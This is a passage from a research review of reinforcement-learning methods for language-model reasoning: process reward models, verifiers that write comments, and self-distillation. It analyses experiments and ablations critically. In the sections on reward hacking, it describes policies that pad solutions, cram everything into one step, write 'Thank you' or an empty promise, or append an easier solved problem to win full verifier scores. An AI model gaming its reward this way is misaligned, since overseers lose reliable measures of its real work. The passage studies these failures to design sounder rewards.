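The full method gains 10.0 points over training without restarts. Restarting from many places accounts for 4.5 of those points, and adding comments accounts for the other 5.5. So a PRM could provide everything needed for a little under half of the gain. When restarting from a single place, the comments add 3.7 points.

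These gaps are too large to dismiss as noise, since accuracy on MATH-500 varied by only 0.2 to 0.5 points between runs. The comments evidently helped, but it is harder to tell which part of them did.

The policy may have benefited from learning what kind of error it had made, as the scalar bottleneck argument predicts, but the sample comments also supply the correction. The comment on √24 also gives the solution to the whole problem, x = −1 ± √6, and another comment explains a sign error in factoring and then gives the correct factors. According to the theory of language feedback, a corrected step is far more informative than a diagnosis. A policy can also copy the correction without using the diagnosis.

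The pattern in the table is also odd if comments help by describing the error. They helped more with many restart points than with one (5.5 points against 3.7), yet only the restart at the faulty step includes the comment on the error. If the first error is in step 5, the other four restarts include at most remarks on steps that the verifier judged correct. Those remarks may be useful in themselves, or a policy that practises with comments may get better at using them. The ablation can't separate these explanations.

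Two simple controls would help, but Zhang and colleagues tested neither. In one, the program would mark the faulty step "incorrect" and show nothing else, so the policy would receive the error's location without an explanation. In the other, the program would describe the type of error without correcting it.

#### Other differences from TANGO

Zhang and colleagues argue that the comparison with TANGO isolates the effect of language, because the two verifiers' accuracy rose almost identically during training. This rules out a better verifier as the explanation, but the systems differ in other ways. STRIDE samples new solutions from partly finished ones and concentrates them on problems the policy has failed. It also leaves step scores out of the reward, which alone seems to add 2.0 points, judging by the last two rows of the ablation.

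Extra computation doesn't explain STRIDE's lead over GRPO. When GRPO ran for the same 40 hours on eight GPUs, it reached 74.4% with more updates and 75.2% with larger batches. TANGO also took 40 hours. But neither baseline used restarts, and the fairest comparison, with a system that uses TANGO's verdicts to choose restart points, is missing.

The version of STRIDE with step scores in the reward is nearly TANGO with restarts and comments added. It scored 82.6%, while TANGO scored 81.4%. On that comparison, restarts and comments together add only 1.2 points, or six problems, to a system that already uses step scores. The benefits of step scores and comments seem to overlap greatly.

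#### Problems with no successes

STRIDE corrected 6.8% of the problems on which every attempt had failed. Outcome rewards provide no training signal on these problems, though TANGO's step scores still can. Restarts without comments are a more useful comparison, and they corrected 3.8%. Restarting from a good position therefore accounted for more than half of STRIDE's rate, and the written comments raised it further. The ablation doesn't include fresh attempts without restarts, which would also have corrected some of these failures.

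### Learning from error messages

STRIDE's verifier reads the same problem and solution as a PRM would, so its comments contain no evidence that a PRM lacks. Running code can supply new facts. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) uses such facts in a method called SDPO. In this setting, a failed program might return the message "division by zero" with the line number and the input that caused it, while a reward of 0 would include none of these details.

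SDPO has the policy write an answer as usual. The same model then reads the feedback and goes back over its answer, token by token, without writing a new one. For each token, the program compares how likely the model finds it with and without the feedback:

A = log (probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

Suppose a policy is asked to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. It writes "range(1, n + 1)" and gets the feedback "Don't include n". If reading the feedback lowers the model's probability of "+ 1" from 0.9 to 0.3, the advantage of "+ 1" is log(0.3/0.9) = −1.10. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get an advantage near zero. The method also computes advantages for likely alternatives to each token, so the update favours particular replacements.

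The text thus reaches the policy as numbers, but there are many of them, and a model computes them with the error message in its context. When a group of attempts includes a success, the context also contains that solution while the model reprocesses the failures.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for a version of GRPO with several recent improvements. They also varied what the model saw when it re-read its answers:

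| Feedback | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Program output, such as error messages | 39.9% |
| A successful solution by the same policy | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

A pass-or-fail reward is enough to identify a successful solution, so the second row requires no information beyond the reward. Adding the program output gains another 5.7 points. Program output alone did slightly worse than GRPO's final result, though after 60 updates rather than GRPO's 80. The output was useful mainly in combination with a working example.

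Another version of SDPO averaged all the token advantages in an answer into one number, which every token shared, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, which is hard to explain if the format is the bottleneck, because both methods used one number per answer. SDPO's number was better because the model had read the feedback before producing it. Using a separate number for each token improved accuracy further, so the format mattered too.

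#### Problems that nobody has solved yet

The case for written feedback is strongest on problems the policy has never solved, because each failed program can still return a new error message. Hübotter and colleagues trained the model on one such problem at a time. On nine very hard problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases. Repeated sampling found one in 41.5% of cases, and showing the model the feedback on its earlier attempts, without training, found one in 35.6%.

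The sample is small, and at least one of the two rivals solved eight of the nine problems. Before training, reading one round of feedback was also not enough for the model to solve most of the hard problems. Updating the model on many error messages gradually enabled it to find solutions, which is consistent with the messages containing information that the reward lacks.

### Gains that don't reach new problems

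SDPO's main result has since become much less impressive. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original experiment trained and tested on the same programming problems. Training used only half of each problem's test cases, but a program that passes those usually passes the rest. The paper repeats the experiment with half of the problems held back from training. The table shows the change in accuracy over 200 updates, in percentage points.

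| Model | SDPO, practised problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The first column uses test cases the policy hadn't seen, to check that it had learned more than the tests themselves. SDPO learned the practised problems faster than GRPO at first, but it got no better at programming in general. It also wrote fewer distinct solutions, which suggests memorisation. With longer training, GRPO overtook SDPO even on the practised problems for both Qwen models.

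Results in science were similar. SDPO and GRPO reached comparable accuracy on the subjects used for training. But training with SDPO on one science subject lowered average accuracy in the other areas by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

These findings mean that the 48.8% is not evidence of better reasoning on new problems. They don't undermine the test on very hard problems, where the aim was to solve the same problem the model practised on.

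Adhinarta and colleagues also tested whether the content of the text matters in a related method, where the model re-reads its mathematical solutions alongside a reference solution. They replaced the reference with the solution to a different problem, or removed it. In one setting, Qwen3-8B started at 19.3% and reached 33.1% after training with the right reference, 33.2% with the wrong one and 44.6% with none. The gain came from imitating the model's longer "thinking" mode, and the reference contributed nothing. STRIDE needs the same control, with comments from other problems in place of the real ones. Until someone runs it, part of the 5.5 points could come from something other than the content of the comments.

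#### Trouble in mathematics

Other teams have had little success with SDPO in mathematics. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that the reward of a Qwen base model fell to zero within 20 updates, and suggests that SDPO suppresses words such as "wait", which mark where a model reconsiders. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes an alternative that delays the collapse, but still finds ordinary GRPO the most robust method for mathematics. That study produced feedback on a failed solution by comparing it with a successful one, and a subtle arithmetic mistake in the model's revised judgement could mislead the policy.

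More facts didn't always help with code either. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), the task was to write fast programs for graphics processors, and the reward already measured performance on a continuous scale. SDPO solved 26.3% with detailed feedback and 30.4% without it. The results with feedback ranged from 18.8% to 35.6% over three runs, so this is weak evidence of harm, but it shows no benefit. When the reward is informative, a written account of the same result may add little.

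### High entropy without better reasoning

SDPO's failures also bear on Zhang and colleagues' claim that STRIDE prevents collapse, which rests on its policy keeping a higher entropy than TANGO's.

*STEPS* (2026) reports that accuracy fell while entropy rose in more than 12 configurations of SDPO and a variant on mathematics problems. Higher entropy can therefore also mean that a policy is becoming less able to identify what works. Nor did higher entropy mean higher accuracy in the SDPO experiment with different kinds of feedback. The most accurate policy (48.3%) had an entropy of 0.38, slightly below the 0.40 of the least accurate (39.9%).

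STRIDE's accuracy rose, so its high entropy was probably not a sign of a problem. But its restarts train the policy on different continuations of the same solution, which could keep entropy high even without comments. Plotting entropy for the version with restarts but no comments would have tested this.

### Comments from a much larger model

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, ran one of the controls that STRIDE lacks. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy. It answers a question, receives a comment from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, and tries again. The goal is to improve its first answer when comments are no longer provided.

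They propose two ways to achieve this. In self-distillation, the policy learns to give its revised answers on the first attempt, without seeing the comment. The advantage of a revised answer is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If one of four first attempts is right and all four revisions are right, each revision gets an advantage of +0.75, whereas it would get zero if the revisions were compared only with each other. In feedback modelling, the policy learns to predict the comment as well as to solve the problem, so every word of the comment becomes a training target.

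The table shows accuracy on the first attempt, in percent. "Two-attempt GRPO" rewards both answers but doesn't otherwise learn from the comments.

| Test | GRPO | Two-attempt GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH-500, DAPO training data | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
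| MATH-500, DeepMath training data | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

The gains are very large on the logic puzzles and 2 to 8 points in mathematics, where the training and test problems differ more.

Song and colleagues tested whether the words mattered by replacing each comment with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked much less well. This is good evidence that detailed comments can teach a policy more than a verdict on the whole answer. But the test didn't compare comments with step scores, because the verdict didn't indicate where the error was.

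The critic's size also makes the result hard to interpret. It has about 30 times as many parameters as the policy, so its comments can contain knowledge that the policy lacks. A PRM of the same size would have this advantage too, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of written feedback from the benefit of a much stronger model. A fair test of the format would have the 235-billion-parameter critic mark each step as right or wrong, and compare training on those marks with training on its comments.

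The results for two-attempt GRPO also make STRIDE's gain more surprising. On most of these tests, rewarding the policy for using comments barely improved its first answers, though Binary Matrix is a striking exception. STRIDE's restart phase trains the policy in much the same way, with comments in the prompt and a reward for the final answer. This phase covers only about 20 of roughly 200 policy updates, yet Zhang and colleagues credit it with a 10-point gain on problems without comments. Restarting from good partial solutions may explain why the training transferred better to those problems, but nobody has tested this.

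### Verifiers that reason in words and return a number

Written analysis can also improve feedback without being shown to the policy. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a verifier that examines each step in writing, then writes and runs a short program to check it. It then uses the result to answer whether the step is correct. The step score is the probability of "yes", so the output is a single number, as with an ordinary PRM.

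On ProcessBench, a 7-billion-parameter version that gave this probability directly scored an F1 of 60.0. With the same problems and labels, the version that reasoned first scored 75.2. Averaging eight separate verifications raised this to 80.5, above the 78.3 of Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM.

Most of the gain came from the written reasoning. With eight verifications, training on reasoning alone gave an F1 of 78.8, compared with 69.6 for training on code checks alone. Better labels helped much less. Zhao and colleagues label a step as good if the policy's success rate after it is at least 80% of the rate before it. These labels raised F1 by 2.0 points over ordinary hard Monte Carlo labels, while reasoning before scoring raised it by 15.2 points.

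Part of that larger gain may come from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that wrote the explanations GenPRM trained on and itself scores 83.7 on ProcessBench. The direct version trained only on the labels.

ThinkPRM, which Khalifa and colleagues described in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), is a verifier that also reasons before it judges. *RL Tango* groups ThinkPRM with GenPRM as verifiers that learn to reason by imitating written examples, whereas TANGO's verifier learns by trial and error.

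GenPRM's score is much more accurate than the direct version's, though both give a single number per step. The direct version's main weakness was that it had to judge a step without working through it, so at least for finding errors, the limit was the verifier's judgement rather than the single number. Accurate scores also stay useful after training with comments. In STRIDE's tests, using a PRM to choose among eight solutions raised the comment-trained policy's accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.6% to 88.2%, and the GRPO policy gained the same 3.6 points.

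Repairing an error is a different task, and GenPRM's text may help with it more than its score does. Zhao and colleagues gave a policy the verifier's analysis of the steps it had marked as wrong and asked for a revised solution. Over three rounds of revision, average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose more than when the policy criticised its own work. They didn't test a policy that saw only which steps had low scores, so the experiment shows that GenPRM is a good critic but not how much its explanations contributed.

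## Whether training on step scores improves reasoning

An accurate step score helps a program choose among finished solutions. Training is a harder test of the score, because the policy changes in whatever way raises its reward, even if its mathematics doesn't improve. This problem, called reward hacking, is a major argument for rewarding only final answers.

### The case for rewarding only the final answer

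DeepSeek, the company that introduced GRPO, tried PRMs early in the project that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, and gave them up. It trained its reasoning model with rule-based rewards instead. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the course of several research projects, lists the team's reasons:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
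- Rewards from a PRM lead to reward hacking, and the PRM needs retraining to keep up with the policy.

A program that compares the final answer with a reference avoids all three problems. None of them arises because the score omits the type of error, so a verifier that named each type would face them too. But DeepSeek described a failed attempt, not a controlled comparison, so its experience is better evidence that PRMs were hard to use than that they can't work.

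Outcome rewards also have a drawback, because they penalise the correct steps before an error along with the error itself. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) found that 88% of 3,000 wrong solutions sampled from a training run contained at least one correct step. On average, the part before the first error made up 34% of the solution.

### Step scores hidden in GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO, even when given only outcome rewards, trains on a kind of step score whenever several solutions in a group begin with the same words.

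Suppose a policy writes four solutions to a problem. Two start with opening X and two with opening Y, and only one solution is right.

| Solution | Opening | Outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | X | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Y | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Y | 0 | −0.58 |

Solutions 1 and 2 both change the probability of opening X, and their advantages average +0.58. A PRM that scored the opening at 0.5, the fraction of its continuations that succeeded, would give it the same advantage. GRPO therefore has the same effect as attaching a Monte Carlo label to each shared opening.

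The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight in the update and that the policy is updated only once per batch. Equal token weighting is now standard in common training software.

The hidden scores matter only if solutions in a group begin with the same tokens. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six solutions, 99.8% of the groups had some overlap of the right kind, though two solutions sharing one more token than the rest were enough to count. The overlap grew during training. Once two solutions diverge, however, each token gets only the outcome advantage of its own solution, and if the whole group fails, every advantage is still zero.

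The theorem describes what outcome rewards already do and adds no information to them. A trained PRM can flag an error in a passage that appears in only one solution, but GRPO's hidden scores can't distinguish that error from the rest of the passage.

Sullivan and Koller also use the result to identify a possible flaw in GRPO. Suppose three of six solutions share an opening and receive rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three receive 0.5 each. The shared opening averages 0.33 and the whole group averages 0.42, so the update discourages the opening, even though the best solution starts with it. This is reasonable, since most attempts from that opening failed. But the update counts the opening three times, once for each solution that shares it, and this extra weight may keep the policy from generating it again.

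Their fix divides the update for each token by the number of solutions that share it. In one of two training settings, training without the fix lowered a Qwen-based model's average on five tests from 51.8% to 48.4%, while training with it raised the average to 55.8%. Nearly half of the difference between the two results therefore came from preventing the drop. In the other setting, the fix raised the average after training from 53.9% to 57.4%. Results with a small Llama model were mixed.

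### Whether outcome rewards teach shortcuts

A policy that reaches the right answer for a bad reason gets the full outcome reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that training will often favour such policies. They contrast genuine reasoning with a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer only on problems like those used in training, and make three assumptions:

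- On the training problems, the shortcut predicts the reward so well that reasoning adds nothing.
- The shortcut is much easier to learn.
- The shortcut can't produce valid intermediate steps.

They conclude from the first two that outcome rewards make the policy more likely to use the shortcut, and that training on more problems of the same kind won't help. They conclude from the third that step checks rule out the shortcut, because a policy that relies on it fails the checks even when its answer is right.

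The conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions, and the third is nearly the conclusion itself. The argument also requires the PRM to detect the invalid steps. Chen and colleagues allow it to miss some, as long as those are not the ones the policy uses as shortcuts. That condition is hard to meet during training, because reward hacking consists of the policy learning to use the invalid steps that the PRM misses.

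Their experiment is more interesting. They took 472 problems from MATH and changed the rules of arithmetic, for example by putting addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Policy | Training | Normal rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | Outcome | 68.0 | 38.1 |
| | Step | 69.9 | 58.7 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Outcome | 79.2 | 43.6 |
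| | Step | 81.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Outcome | 46.4 | 22.0 |
| | Step | 47.8 | 36.8 |

The two kinds of training differ by less than two points under normal rules but by 15 to 30 points under changed rules. The outcome-trained models often restated the new rule correctly and then used the old one in their calculations.

If this holds up, it is a strong result for step scores, obtained without error types. But Chen and colleagues don't say how they built the step rewards. If the step checks penalised a return to the normal rules, the step-trained models had practised the skill the test measures. The comparison also lacks the models' scores before training. The models learned the normal rules in pretraining, so outcome rewards may have failed to remove an existing habit rather than taught it.

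### Why adding up step scores goes wrong

Even accurate step scores can create new shortcuts if the training formula combines them badly. Standard reinforcement learning and the step-score version of GRPO both credit each step with the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) identify this sum as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead of the sum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, and the steps after it get 0.

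Consider a solution with two planning steps, a false calculation and a wrong answer, scored on a scale from −1 to 1. The credits below are those before the program subtracts a baseline:

| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | 0.9 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| 2. Planning | 0.9 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| 3. False calculation | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 4. Wrong answer | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

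Training on the sum of the step scores encourages planning and discourages any attempt to calculate. Training on the minimum score discourages every step up to the error. This wrongly penalizes the planning steps, but an outcome reward would too.

The next table compares the total reward for several solutions, using 0.9 as the score of every sound or idle step:

| Solution | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
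| Four sound steps that solve the problem | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| The same steps and two idle ones | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| The failed solution above | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| Its two planning steps alone | 1.8 | 0.9 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a policy can increase it by padding a good solution or by leaving out the part that might go wrong. Using the minimum step score instead removes the incentive to pad but not the incentive to stop early, since the two planning steps alone receive as much reward as a full solution.

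#### Training results

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems, using scores from a PRM they had trained on PRM800K. When they used the sum of the step scores to train the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training.

The minimum worked much better. The last column adds outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems:

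| Policy | Before training | Outcome rewards | Step scores | Step scores and some outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as outcome rewards, although the policy's training used no reference answers. This is encouraging for problems without a known answer. Runs with step scores also needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

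The advantage of combining the two rewards is less certain. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the advantage comes from AMC 2023, where the model trained on both rewards solved 33 of the 40 problems and the models trained on only one each solved 24. On the other four tests, all three models average between 45% and 46%.

Training on the sum of step scores can also work. According to *Logs of PURE*, the team's published training records, it was stable and reached an average of 51.2% when all 8,000 problems had reference answers. Training on the minimum reached 50.9% with the same data. The choice between sum and minimum seems to matter mainly when few outcome rewards are available to constrain the policy.

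#### Three ways of hacking the scores

Cheng and colleagues saw three kinds of reward hacking. In the first, the policy wrote plans but solved nothing, as we would expect from the example with the sum.

In the second, the policy put its whole solution into one enormous step. This happened when the program subtracted the group's average step score from every step's score. Solutions with more steps had more of these subtractions, so the policy could increase its total reward by writing fewer steps.

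In the third pattern, the policy wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right, so it gave these replies high scores without access to whether a solution would follow. Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually showed this pattern. Using the minimum only delayed it, in one run until update 270.

The formula caused the first two failures, and changing it fixed them. The third occurred because the reward did not check whether the policy had answered the question. The response "Thank you" contains no arithmetic error and skips no inference, so even a verifier that classified every error by type would find none. Reference answers for 800 problems were enough to add the missing check.

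A fourth failure is a better argument for scoring different types of fault separately. In a run that used both kinds of reward, with the step scores doubled, some long and highly repetitive solutions passed the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates. The PRM hadn't learned to penalise endless repetition, so a separate score for redundancy might have prevented the collapse, but it would have had to detect repetition reliably. When the team gave no reward to solutions that a simple measure of repetition flagged, the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the measure missed.

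### Solutions that grow or shrink with the formula

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, ran into similar problems with a verifier that explains its judgement of each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. They trained it without reference answers. Another model checked every solution 16 times, and each step got the label that most of the checks gave it.

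They then compared four ways of rewarding a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. Accuracy is the average over MATH-500 and the AIME tests of 2024 and 2025:

| Design | How the reward works | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | The whole solution gets 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not | 41.1% |
| Blend | 60% verdict, 40% share of steps marked correct | Lowest of the four |
| Selective | The verdict sets the advantage, which applies only to steps whose marks agree with it | 44.0% |
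| TANGO's formula | 80% verdict advantage, 20% step advantage | 41.2% |

Training on reference answers reached about 38%. The selective design lowers the probability of only the incorrect steps in a rejected solution and raises the probability of only the correct steps in an accepted one. This avoids the main problem people raise with outcome rewards, which is that they penalise sound opening steps.

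But the ranking is uncertain. In the main results, the verdict-only policy scores 85.4%, 30.0% and 20.0% on the same three tests, an average of 45.1%. The same design varies by four points between two sets of results in one paper, more than the selective design's lead.

The blend did badly because the policy padded its solutions with extra steps. If the verifier rejects a solution with three correct steps and one wrong one, the step part of the reward is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. Splitting each correct step into three makes nine of ten steps correct and raises the reward to 0.36. The policy used 19 steps on one problem early in training and 39 later, spreading simple additions over several steps. The selective design had the same weakness without a penalty on the number of steps, because the verifier marked few errors in very long solutions.

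TANGO's formula had the opposite effect, because it gives a correct step a lower score when the solution has more steps. Suppose one perfect solution has a single step and another has ten. The single step scores 1 and each of the ten scores 0.1, so the average across all eleven steps is 0.18. After the program subtracts this average, the single step has a score of +0.82 and each of the ten has −0.08. Without a penalty to prevent it, the policy learned to put the whole solution into one step.

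In both cases, the policy raised its reward by changing how it divided the solution into steps, without improving the mathematics. Labelling the errors by type wouldn't have prevented this as long as the reward still depended on the number of steps.

#### A verifier that explains itself can be fooled too

The most damaging hack in *ScalePRM* affected even the simplest design. At first, Rahman and colleagues didn't require a single final answer with nothing after it, and the policy learned to attempt the problem and then append a different one that it could solve. The verifier gave full marks for the appended solution, while test accuracy fell to almost zero.

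The verifiers that judged every step were giving perfect rewards within 50 to 100 updates, whether or not they wrote explanations. A verifier that gave only an overall verdict took about 400 updates to do so. Here the judgement was wrong, and a simple format rule prevented the error, while written explanations didn't.

With that rule in place, explanations helped. When the policy received only the verdict, it reached 41.1% with the verifier that explained its judgements, 34.0% with one that marked steps without explaining, and 33.5% with one that gave only a verdict. The policy never saw the explanations, so they seem to have helped by improving the verifier's judgement, as with GenPRM.

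Training with the explaining verifier also beat training with reference answers on all six tests that Rahman and colleagues used, with an average of 47.4% against 43.9%. One possible reason is that the verifier can reject a right answer that the policy reached through faulty steps. But the reward was a single verdict per solution, so the improvement evidently didn't require a more informative reward, and the result supports better verifiers more than it supports step scores.

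### Step scores mixed with outcome rewards

In a brief experiment, Ding, Lv and colleagues (*PRPO*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on step scores alone. The model's solutions became shorter and eventually turned into meaningless strings.

Ding and colleagues suggest that outputs may shorten because negative advantages accumulate. Suppose a solution opens with four passages that have an advantage of −0.3 each, followed by a good one with +0.8. The opening totals −1.2, so the update makes the policy less likely to reach the good passage. Repeated updates like this could leave only short outputs. They call their mathematical argument for this incomplete. It doesn't explain, for example, why a policy that abandons one opening would stop writing rather than switch to another of the same length.

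The PRPO method rescales each step score with a fixed mean of 0.5 and a fixed standard deviation of 0.289, then adds an outcome advantage to every token. A step score of 0.3 becomes −0.69. If the answer is right and half the group's answers are wrong, the outcome adds 1, for a total of +0.31. Training therefore still reinforces this step, but less strongly than a step with a higher score.

Accuracy on MATH, in percent, was as follows:

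| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| Outcome plus average step score | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| PURE | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| PRPO | 64.4 | 72.0 |

All three ways of adding step scores improved on GRPO, by 6 to 16 problems out of 500. They differed by at most five problems, so the exact formula seems to matter less when outcome rewards are present. However, adding step scores to the reward lowered STRIDE's accuracy by two points.

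Outcome rewards also don't guarantee stability. When Ding and colleagues rescaled step scores by the mean and spread of each group instead of fixed values, the smaller model reached 64.0% but then fell to almost zero from the sixth epoch (pass through the training problems). They attribute the fall to the comparison within each group, which gives a strongly negative advantage to a sound step that scores slightly lower than the rest once most steps are good. If so, the rescaling caused the fall, and the PRM may have scored the steps correctly.

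How the program divides a solution mattered even more. PRPO cuts it at the tokens where the policy was most uncertain, which often mark a turn in the argument. With cuts at regular intervals, accuracy fell to 29.8%, and with random cuts to 2.4%, far below GRPO without any PRM. A piece cut at random may contain the end of a sound step and the start of a faulty one, so no single score fits it. DeepSeek's first objection, that a step is hard to define, therefore matters in practice. A verifier that returned error types would have the same problem, because it would also apply them to the wrong stretch of text.

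### High rewards for worthless solutions

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO, using only PRM scores as the reward. They report that rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, but this summary combines two runs that failed in different ways.

| PRM | What it scores | Final reward | Accuracy |
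|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Chance of success, taken at the last step | Above 0.8 | 3–4% at its peak |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Correctness, taken at the worst step | 1.0 | 0% |

With the Qwen PRM, the policy soon wrote only one sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no error and is the only step, so it is also the worst step, and a perfect score is consistent with what the PRM measures. PURE's "Thank you" showed the same weakness, which is that nothing checks whether the response contains an answer. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) makes a related criticism, that most PRMs classify steps in isolation and ignore how they depend on one another.

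The Skywork PRM is supposed to estimate the chance of success, but it gave high scores to elaborate solutions that almost always failed, so those scores were inaccurate.

To find out what had raised these scores, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy's solutions had an average score of 0.246. After training, the average was 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounts for

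(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

of the gain. The other 57% survived the rewording, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning either, since the policy still solved almost none of the training problems. The 43% applies only to the Skywork run.

A policy this small can solve hardly any AIME problems. It had few correct solutions to learn from, so training could hardly raise its accuracy even with a good PRM, though it could easily raise the reward. PURE's runs on easier problems improved for hundreds of updates before reward hacking began. The experiment shows that PRM scores can become meaningless under training, but it isn't a fair measure of how soon that happens in ordinary use.

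The paper's other attacks also raised the scores of faulty solutions, though some PRMs resisted them much better than others.

Written feedback would have helped in the Skywork run only if the verifier had understood the solutions better.

### Comparing rewards with a very small model

All of these failures involve a learned PRM. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, avoid one by comparing each calculation in a solution with the worked solution in GSM8K. Their process reward is the share of steps that match, with a penalty for solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters using GRPO and five different rewards:

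| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

The process reward beat the outcome reward by ten percentage points, or about 130 of the 1,319 test problems. This suggests that step rewards can help a weak model considerably when the checks are reliable. But the process reward was also based on complete worked solutions and not just final answers. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the mix with little weight on steps scored low because the two rewards conflicted, but each result comes from a single training run, so the low score may be chance.

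The quality of the reasoning is harder to judge. The paper's summary credits the process reward with more valid steps and a length closer to the reference. The detailed results, from 45 problems, show the reverse:

| Weight on steps | Valid solutions | Deviation in length | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 6.5 steps | 64% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 3.5 steps | 84% |
| 0 | 40% | 3.6 steps | 77% |

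A solution counts as valid here if its reasoning has no contradictions or unsupported jumps, regardless of whether its final answer is correct. Training with the process reward alone produced the most correct answers but the least coherent solutions.

GPT-4o also sorted the errors by type. Models trained on step rewards alone often produced reasoning that contradicted itself, while outcome-trained models made more errors in derivation and arithmetic. This fits how the step reward worked, since comparing individual calculations with a reference discourages wrong numbers but doesn't test whether the steps agree with each other.

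Among the failures in these training runs, the contradictions come closest to what the scalar bottleneck argument predicts. A separate consistency score, like the one in PathFinder-PRM, would have addressed them directly. Yet giving the final answer a weight of just 0.1 raised the share of valid solutions from 22% to 60% and lowered accuracy by less than three points. The size of that improvement is uncertain, with only 45 problems and one run each, but it required no information about the type of error.
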